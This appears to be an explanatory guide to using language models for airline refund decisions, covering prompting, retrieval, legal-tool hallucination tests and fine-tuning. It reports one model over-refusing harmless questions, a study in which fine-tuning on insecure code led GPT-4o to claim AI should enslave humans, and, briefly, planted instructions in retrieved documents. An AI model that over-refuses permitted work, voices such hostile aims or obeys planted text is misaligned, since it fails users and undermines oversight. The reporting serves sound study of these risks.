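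This is a serious objection to Sclar and colleagues' figures, because they mostly scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. It matters less to an airline whose software reads the verdict. If the code searches for "not owed" and the model writes "no refund is due", the clerk would understand the answer but the code would miss it, so the sensitivity is real for that system. Stricter output formats solve more of this problem than better wording does.

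Hua and colleagues also had human readers mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 versions. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect. On a set of very hard science questions, this share was 52%. For the remaining 27% of the 300 questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct, even though average accuracy hardly moved.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, a study from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version 198 doctoral-level science questions, 100 times for each wording, at temperature zero. One wording began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer". On GPT-4o, the choice between these two made no significant difference over the whole set, but on single questions it shifted the rate of correct answers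 by up to 61 percentage points in favour of "please" and up to 63 in favour of the order. These are the most extreme of 198 comparisons, so chance will have exaggerated some of them, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences of that size over 100 runs.

The share of questions that GPT-4o passed was about 18 percentage points lower when Meincke and colleagues required a correct answer in all 100 runs than when they required one in at least 51. Removing the line of the prompt that specified the answer format lowered the stricter score by about 9 points and barely changed the looser one. The line seems to have made GPT-4o's answers more consistent without helping it answer many more questions.

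*Order Matters* (2025) separated the effect of ordering examples from that of choosing them. It reports that order still has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to identify. Overall, average accuracy now varies less with changes to the prompt than the early studies suggested, but the answer in a particular case can still depend on the prompt's wording, and that answer is the one that matters to the passenger. Hua's and Meincke's tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models may vary less, but the airline can find out only by testing the model it uses.

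### Requests that arrive in pieces

The tests so far gave the model a complete request, but passengers seldom write one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform when the same information arrives over several messages. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until he is ready, then gives the numbers one at a time.

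Average performance across 15 models fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the information was spread over several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models reached 95% of their original scores, so most of the loss comes from spreading out the information rather than from rewriting it. In the two models tested for this, two messages were enough to cause the loss.

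Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score across runs of the same task, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points. The two reasoning models tested did no better than the others.

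Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have happened because the models often attempted a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that attempt. In the refund case, a passenger might first ask for her money back and mention that she has the cheapest ticket. The model replies that such tickets are not refundable. When she adds that the airline moved her flight by five hours, the refusal is already in the context, and the model may defend it in its next reply.

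Repeating the information only partly helps. In a smaller test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the complete instruction at once and 59% when it got the instruction in pieces over several messages. The score rose to 77% when a final message restated everything, and to 65% when each message restated all the earlier pieces. In both cases the false start remains in the context, which a new conversation with the complete request avoids.

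The study's main weakness is its simulated users, since real people don't release facts one by one from a list. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the loss, because every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the facts and real ones may not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the loss occurs but attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of capability. They report a method that reduces the loss significantly. Either explanation gives the airline a reason to collect the booking, fare and schedule change on a form before the model writes anything.

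### What the clerk still has to check

A model can apply last year's fare rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The clerk cannot tell from the answer whether the prompt contains the current rule for this type of ticket, so she has to check.

She then has to compare the facts in the answer with the passenger's message and look for facts that nobody supplied, especially after a long exchange. Türkoğlu warns that a readable explanation does not prove an answer correct, so the clerk should redo the deciding step herself. Here that means checking that five hours is more than three, which takes seconds. With a forty-page contract, checking could take as long as doing the work without the model.

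Running the prompt again with a reworded instruction is an easy way to choose which claims need the closest reading. If the two verdicts differ, the clerk should judge the claim from scratch. Matching verdicts may still both be wrong, because a missing fact or a biased set of examples affects both runs. So somebody should also compare the share of claims refused each week with the share the clerks refused in the past, and reread the refused claims if the share jumps after a change of wording or model.

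## Answering from retrieved documents

A prompt works only if somebody puts the right rule into it. With retrieval, search software finds the rule and adds it to the prompt, so the clerk, or a passenger on the airline's website, only has to ask the question. Retrieval suits an airline with many fare rules that change often, because replacing a document is quicker than retraining a model. But it also involves more steps, and mistakes in several of them can spoil the answer before the model starts writing.

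### One question, from the rulebook to the reply

When the passenger with the cheapest ticket writes, "You moved my flight by five hours. Can I get my money back?", some of the work of answering her is already done. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), a report on three systems from Deakin University in Australia, separates an indexing process, which normally runs while engineers build the system, from a query process, which runs for every question.

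Indexing begins by splitting the documents into passages, or chunks. If the passages are too short, some questions become unanswerable, and if they are too long, irrelevant text gets into the answers. A cut can also separate a rule from its exception. In an airline's rulebook, one passage might end with "tickets in this fare are not refundable" and the next begin with "unless the airline moves the departure by more than three hours", and a search could return only the first. Cutting at the rulebook's section breaks avoids most of these problems.

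A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and their vectors go into a database. If the airline changes its embedding model, it has to convert every passage again.

When a message arrives, many systems first have a language model rewrite it as a complete query. A student using Deakin's course tutor might type "Explain this concept further". A search engine can't use that until the model adds the concept from earlier in the conversation. Similarly, if a passenger left out her fare type, the software would have to add it from her booking. The system then turns the query into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar.

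Searching by meaning can match "money back" to "refundable", but searching by words is sometimes better. Lewis and colleagues compared their trained search with BM25, a standard method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. On one set of factual questions, 44% of the system's answers exactly matched the correct answer with the trained search, compared with 32% with BM25. For checking factual claims, BM25 was slightly ahead, at 75.1% against 74.5%, perhaps because the claims mostly concerned named people and things. Fare codes and flight numbers are also names, so an airline might run both searches and merge the results.

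A reranker then reads each candidate passage together with the question and ranks the passages by how likely they are to contain the answer. The software puts the top passages, the question and an instruction such as "answer only from these documents" into the context, and the model writes the reply. To get citations, engineers can label each passage with its file name and section and tell the model to repeat the label after each claim. Other systems write the answer first and then look for matching sources. Neither method guarantees that the cited passage supports the claim.

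### The formula behind retrieval

Lewis and colleagues wrote the method as a sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage, and the sum runs over the k passages with the highest search scores. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight the search gives to a passage. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model produces answer y given the question and that passage. The probability of an answer is therefore a weighted average over the passages, with higher-ranked passages counting for more. The formula is approximate because it ignores passages below the top k.

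Suppose the search returns three passages for the passenger's question:

| Passage | Search weight | Probability of "owed" after reading it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fare rule | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Last year's rule, without the three-hour exception | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Baggage rule | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.62, so "owed" is the more likely verdict. If the current rule is missing from the index, the other two passages split all the weight in the same ratio as before, 0.75 to 0.25. The probability of "owed" then falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though the model reads the passages as well as before.

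Most systems no longer calculate this sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes FiD, a 2021 design that gives the model all the passages together so that it can draw on several at once. An airline that rents a model would normally do the same by putting the passages into one prompt. The model then sets how much weight each passage gets, and nobody can look those weights up in a table. The two factors still distinguish the two steps that have to go right, finding the passage and reading it.

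### How much of the error comes from the search

An airline can measure the search and the model's answering separately if somebody marks the passage that holds the answer to each test question. For example, the search might find the right passage for 85% of questions, and the model might answer correctly 92% of the time when it has that passage and 30% of the time when it does not.

- Correct with the passage: 0.85 × 0.92 = 78.2%
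- Correct without it: 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%
- Total correct: 82.7%

The remaining 17.3% are errors. Of these, 10.5 percentage points come from questions where the search missed the passage (0.15 × 0.70) and 6.8 from questions where the model had the passage but still failed (0.85 × 0.08). A perfect search would raise accuracy to 92%, a gain of 9.3 points rather than 10.5, because the model would misread some of the newly found passages. With the current search, a model that reads correctly 96% of the time would add only 3.4 points. The airline should therefore improve the search first, which it could not have worked out from the 82.7% total alone.

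These shares change once real passengers use the system and ask questions the testers did not think of. Barnett and colleagues conclude that engineers can validate a retrieval system only while it is in operation.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Barnett and colleagues list seven failure points, from missing content to incomplete answers, drawn from the three Deakin systems. They tested one of these systems on 1,000 biomedical questions, but they do not report how often each failure occurred. The table below adapts their list, adds conflicting sources and unsupported citations, and gives a check for each failure. The checks require a log of the search results and of the full text sent to the model.

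| What went wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| The collection lacks the document or holds an old version | Look for the document by hand and compare its date with the current rule |
| The search missed the passage | Look for the passage in the search results |
| The software left the passage out of the context | Compare the search results with the text sent to the model |
| The model ignored or misread the passage | Ask again with only that passage in the context |
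| Two sources conflict | Remove one of them and see whether the answer changes |
| The citation does not support the claim | Open the source and read the cited passage |
| The model answered without enough evidence | Ask whether a careful reader could answer from the retrieved text alone |

A retrieval system that otherwise works can answer badly if its document collection is out of date. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index came from the matching year, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index and 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index. Changing the index was enough to update the answers, which is the main advantage of retrieval.

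Many collections hold both old and new versions of the same document. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026), a benchmark by one independent researcher, simulates this with 80 invented company policies, each in a current and a superseded version. When the search took account of each document's status and year, it ranked the required document first for 90% of the questions. Without that step it did so for only 48%, as would be expected if it could hardly distinguish the versions. An airline should therefore store each rule's start and end dates, or remove expired rules from the index.

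When the search misses a passage in the collection, the airline can try smaller or larger passages, a different embedding model or a higher k. An agent can also search again if the first results look poor. If the passage was in the context and the model still failed, other text may have interfered. Barnett and colleagues saw this mostly when the context contained a lot of irrelevant or contradictory material. If the model fails even when given only the passage, improving the search will not help.

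The model can also mix what it reads with what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues had one version of their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway and tracked which passage influenced each word. A passage naming *A Farewell to Arms* strongly influenced the start of the title but had little influence on the rest, which the model could apparently complete from memory. On one set of questions, when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. This is useful for trivia, but a model answering a customer's refund question could give another airline's rule in the same way.

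Models handle conflicting sources more easily when a date shows which source to follow. In Shams's benchmark, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google succeeded roughly 90% of the time, about as often with conflicting evidence as without it, possibly because the documents were labeled with their status and year. The legal research tools discussed below did much worse when resolving a conflict depended on knowing which court outranks the other.

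A retrieved document can also contain planted instructions that the model may follow, so anything the public can edit or send in needs stricter limits than the airline's own rulebook.

### When the model should not answer

If the retrieved text doesn't settle the question, the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking for more information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

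Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can do it while the system is running. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort the questions in three test sets by whether the context was sufficient.

Even with sufficient context, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With insufficient context, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others drew on what the model had learned in training. A system that always abstains on insufficient context would lose those correct answers. That loss seems acceptable for a refund verdict, since the clerk can't tell whether an answer of "owed"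 is justified or a lucky guess.

Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is intended, because the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also became more likely to answer when the documents were insufficient.

Joren and colleagues reduced the problem by using a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. The system abstained when the predicted risk passed a set threshold. Among the questions it answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. A refund desk could set a strict threshold and send the questions the system didn't answer to a clerk. Training the language model on examples that end in "I don't know"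 worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

A sufficiency check would not have caught that the passenger's rule was missing its exception. "Tickets in this fare are not refundable" plausibly answers her question, and nothing in the sentence shows that it is incomplete. Joren and colleagues deliberately let a context count as sufficient even when it is wrong, because the check has to work without access to the correct answer.

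Retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without the paragraphs to 9.2% with them. The share changed markedly for eight of the eleven models, but stayed very low for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

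Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed sets judged safe, so harmful documents do not explain most of those answers. In some of the answers that followed safe sets, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage on how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding tracking. In others it added its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the request to summarise sources looks unlike the requests that developers train models to refuse, but they did not test this.

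Low rates of unsafe answers can be misleading too. Google's Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22% of a set of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, so it looked safe partly because it couldn't use the documents. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a more recent benchmark for retrieval systems. It makes sense for an airline to test refusals with its own documents connected, including requests for legal advice on a claim, because a supplier's results for the model without documents may not apply.

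### Supported by a document and still wrong

Many teams check a retrieval system by asking whether its answers are grounded, meaning supported by the retrieved documents. This catches made-up claims, but a grounded claim is still false when the document is false or is about someone else's case. For example, if the software loads another passenger's booking, the model can pass the check by quoting that passenger's fare rule word for word.

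Shams tested this kind of mix-up by giving the models evidence from the wrong session. In a typical case, the correct period was 45 days but the wrong session's document gave 30, so the model answered 30. The benchmark counted an answer as grounded if it cited at least one document and cited only documents the search had returned. By this standard, 78% to 79% of the runs with wrong-session evidence were grounded but failed. None of these runs could have succeeded, because success required retrieving the correct document, which was deliberately left out. The figure therefore measures how often a citation check would have missed the error.

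*LayerRAG-Bench* also claims substantial false passes for stale evidence in its summary, but its results do not support this. Only 0.4% to 0.7% of the runs with stale documents gave an answer that was grounded but failed, because the models seldom produced a usable answer from those documents. An answer based on an old rule could still pass a groundedness check in another system, but this benchmark gives little evidence of how often that happens. Its invented policies are also tidier than a real company's files, and an answer field in the document labels may have made the task easier.

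A groundedness check therefore needs other checks beside it. Ordinary code can compare the booking number in the retrieved record with the one in the request, and the rule's dates with the ticket's date. These exact comparisons don't need a language model, and they would have caught the mix-up that the citation check missed.

### The 2024 tests of legal research tools

Legal publishers promoted retrieval heavily after courts reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said that relying on its trusted content avoided hallucinations. Neither company published evidence for these claims, which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested in *Hallucination-Free?*.

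The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers gave each question to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, then graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48.

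An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on about a fifth and gave incomplete answers to 62%. Its hallucination rate over all questions was close to that of Lexis+ AI.

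That last comparison makes the tool that answered fewer questions look more reliable. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI when only answered questions are counted. A buyer therefore needs to know both the share of questions a tool answers and how often those answers are wrong. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 over the whole set of questions, so retrieval did help.

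Magesh and colleagues examined the documents each tool had retrieved to look for likely causes of its hallucinations. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, where the tool misread relevant text, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, so the two companies would have needed different fixes. One question concerned an airline's request to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on requests to dismiss bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was really about negligence.

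Some answers were misleading even though their citations linked to real cases. Lexis+ AI presented a ruling on vehicle searches as current law while citing the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided about repaying a fraudulent loan. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by someone else. A reader who only checks that the link works would accept all three answers. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them means reading the source.

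In May 2024, Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. It pointed out that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. This is a fair explanation for the many incomplete answers, since the product searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. But Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, which was more suitable. Stanford agreed to extend the study after others also questioned its method and fairness, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company then granted access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI.

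Thomson Reuters next disputed the Stanford study's questions. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), it put its tool's accuracy at about 90%, based on how customers use it. In written answers published in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company described tests using hundreds of real research questions, in which two lawyers graded each result and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the comparison in which it came out ahead.

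The figures of 42% and 90% may both be right for the questions they were based on. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary work. They also counted correct answers without sources as incomplete. They have good grounds for rejecting the advertising, and even by the company's own figure, one answer in ten is inaccurate. A lawyer who asks twenty questions a week would get about two inaccurate answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the accurate ones.

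These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests in April 2024, and the researchers noticed answers changing while they worked. A law firm choosing a product today should run its own questions on the current version and have a lawyer read the cited passages, as Magesh's team did.

### When the whole rulebook fits into the context

A law library is far too large for any model's context, but an airline's refund rules may fit easily. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a 40-page rulebook is perhaps 30,000, so the airline could include the whole rulebook in every prompt instead of searching it.

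Giving the model the whole document removes every failure that comes from splitting, searching and ranking. In the worked example, the right passage would be present for all questions instead of 85% of them. The model may read it less well among 40 pages of other rules, but the airline still gains as long as accuracy stays above 82.7%. This is easy to test by asking the same model the same questions, once with the retrieved passages and once with the whole document.

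Research offers only partial guidance on how much text to include. Deakin's course tutor answered more accurately with a context of about 8,000 tokens than with 4,000. Joren and colleagues found that going from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly raised the share of questions with sufficient context, while going to 10,000 added almost nothing. They also cite work showing that models can overlook information in the middle of a long context. An and colleagues found that more documents made unsafe answers more likely. These results show that adding text can make answers worse as well as better, but all these contexts are short by current standards, so the results do not set a limit for today's models.

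Retrieval remains necessary when the collection is too large for the model to read at once, or when users have different access rights, because the search can leave out files a user isn't allowed to see. It also costs less per question, since the model reads a few passages instead of the whole rulebook. A short passage is easier for the clerk to check, though a precise section reference in a long document helps nearly as much.

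The airline can also use the search to pick a document and then insert all of it into the model's context. For the passenger's fare rule, perhaps two pages long, the model would then receive the three-hour exception along with the sentence that says her ticket is not refundable.

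## Fine-tuning a model on examples

Retrieval can only supply what somebody has written down. An experienced refund clerk makes judgements that aren't in any rulebook, such as whether a vague complaint counts as a claim or how formal a letter should be. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on her past decisions, which show how she makes these judgements.

### From past claims to a trained model

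Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples. For the airline, these are past messages paired with the clerk's verdicts. The examples should look like the prompts the model will receive in use, so if the live system adds the fare rule to each message, the examples need it too. Someone also has to check the verdicts, because training reproduces the clerk's mistakes along with her good decisions.

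Before training, the airline sets aside part of the collection, perhaps one claim in five, as a test set. All messages about one booking should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the test may include cases the model was trained on.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y_t for the t-th token of the desired output, and the sum runs over all its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the clerk's whole answer. Suppose the answer is "not owed", and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and then "owed" a probability of 0.95. The answer's probability is 0.57 and its loss is 0.56. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.06.

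For each batch of examples, the software calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on a desired token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token at 0.2 gets a push of 0.8 and one at 0.99 gets 0.01, so examples the model already reproduces hardly change its weights.

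The formula rewards agreement with past verdicts, so a model can score well on average while refusing every claim on the cheapest tickets. If clerks refused 97 of every 100 such claims, that model matches their verdicts on 97% of them. The airline should report test results separately for the exceptions, the claims that clerks approved. A test set with 200 claims on the cheapest tickets would contain only about six exceptions, so it needs extra ones.

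The airline also has to compare the tuned model with the untuned one, on old tasks as well as the new one. Training might raise accuracy on refund verdicts from 88% to 95% but lower it on sorting baggage complaints from 91% to 84%, and the airline would miss the drop if it tested only refund verdicts. The untuned model should get the best prompt the desk can write. Otherwise the airline may attribute to training a gain that better instructions would have produced.

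### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, and large models have billions. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

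W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, where 8 is the rank. Their product has the same shape as W, so software can add the two. B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trained values, which is 0.39% of the number of values in W. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor.

This saving limits what training can change, because BA can alter the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. Google Cloud offers a similar setting, called adapter size, and warns that a larger adapter needs more examples and longer training.

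LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning because it adjusts fewer weights, and training software stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Türkoğlu describes QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes of memory, whereas the weights alone would take 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits. They did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at that size. They also found that training on 9,000 selected conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 public instruction examples, so a refund desk may gain more from checking its examples than from collecting thousands more.

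### Where examples help

Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for strict output formats, classification, extracting details such as names from text, and matching a house style or tone. People can often recognise a good output in these tasks more easily than they can describe one. For example, a clerk who struggles to define a suitably apologetic letter can still pick out 300 good ones.

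Fine-tuning can also lower the cost of each request, because the prompt no longer needs long instructions and worked examples. If these take up 3,000 tokens and the desk handles 400 claims a day, leaving them out saves 1.2 million tokens a day. The airline has to weigh that saving against the cost of preparing the examples, training and retesting. Google Cloud advises starting with prompts and turning to fine-tuning if errors persist.

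Fine-tuning may leave the clerk with less to check. Google's developer guide of late 2025 suggested turning off or minimizing a tuned model's intermediate reasoning, because Google Cloud's supervised training leaves that reasoning out. This makes answers cheaper, but the clerk sees only the answer, without the steps that led to it.

### Teaching the model new facts

The airline might hope to avoid searching its rulebook by training the model on all of it. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, using 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' original training. They fine-tuned three small models on the relevant Wikipedia articles, and separately gave the untuned models passages from the same articles. In another test, they also trained the models on ten rewordings of each passage.

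| Model | Untuned | With retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Retrieval was much more accurate than fine-tuning, and training on the plain articles made Llama 2 worse. Combining the methods didn't help either. Mistral scored 81.0% with both, less than with retrieval alone. Accuracy rose with each reworded version of the articles added to the training data, which led Ovadia and colleagues to suggest that a model must be trained on a new fact in many forms before it can use it.

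The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage in the collection. Retrieval's lead was smaller on five exam subjects, including anatomy and astronomy, but it still beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons. Those retrieval scores came from the best of five settings for the number of passages retrieved. The models were small and are now old. They were also fine-tuned on running text, so the results don't show what training on questions and answers would do.

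In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions and answers. They first asked the untuned model each question with ten different sets of examples, and collected 17 answers for each set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

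The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it answered more of the other questions wrongly. A simple formula fitted the pattern well:

accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 41% once the model has learned the known half. It drops to about 36% once the model has also learned the unknown half.

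Fine-tuning did the most damage when every training example was a fact the model didn't know. On facts that the untuned model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. The study counted wrong answers to short factual questions, so its figures don't show how often a tuned model would invent something in a letter.

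In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found the same effect in newer models. They trained models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the model was trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

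Kaplan and colleagues then investigated why models forget by teaching them invented facts about two kinds of name. After a model learned that a made-up town called Bergadena is in Greece, along with many similar facts, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes instead of town-like names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things. This could matter for an airline whose fares have names like "Light" and "Light Plus", though none of these studies tested fare rules.

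It is safer to keep the rule in a document and fine-tune the model to apply it. Each training example would then contain the rule in force at the time, so the verdict depends on the text in the context. When the limit changes from three hours to four, the airline should use its test claims to check that the verdicts change too.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can damage a model's skills as well as its knowledge of facts, because the same weights serve many tasks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) trained models on programming and mathematics and measured how well they kept their earlier abilities. After fine-tuning on programming instructions, a fully tuned model scored 0.414 on the earlier abilities and one tuned with rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the scores were 0.559 and 0.567. Longer training generally caused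 more forgetting.

LoRA might forget less than full fine-tuning only because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. But at high learning rates, where each training step changes the weights a lot, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for older tasks recovered about four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

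Another remedy restrains the model's outputs and lets the weights move as they need to. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained a model on known facts, froze a copy of it, and then continued training with a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss, and L_distill is a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the copy's probability for a token and q is the model's. If the copy splits its probability 70 to 30 between two tokens, a model with a 75 to 25 split has a divergence of 0.006, and one with a 90 to 10 split has a divergence of 0.15.

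With this penalty, accuracy on the well-known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Penalties on the weights worked much less well. This fits *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the shift in a model's outputs on the new task, measured with the same divergence, predicts how much it forgets.

Half of the training facts in Kaplan's main experiment were new to the model, which is unusual for practical fine-tuning. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level in any run, but only 2.6 points below the untuned model's. An airline refund desk that trains a model on format and verdicts should probably expect a loss nearer 2.6 points. If the airline buys fine-tuning as a service, it may not be able to add the penalty. Google Cloud lets customers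 set the number of passes, the adapter size and the learning rate, and saves intermediate versions, so the airline can at least choose a version from before accuracy began to fall.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

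About 20% of the tuned model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The untuned GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect also appeared in other models, mostly at lower rates.

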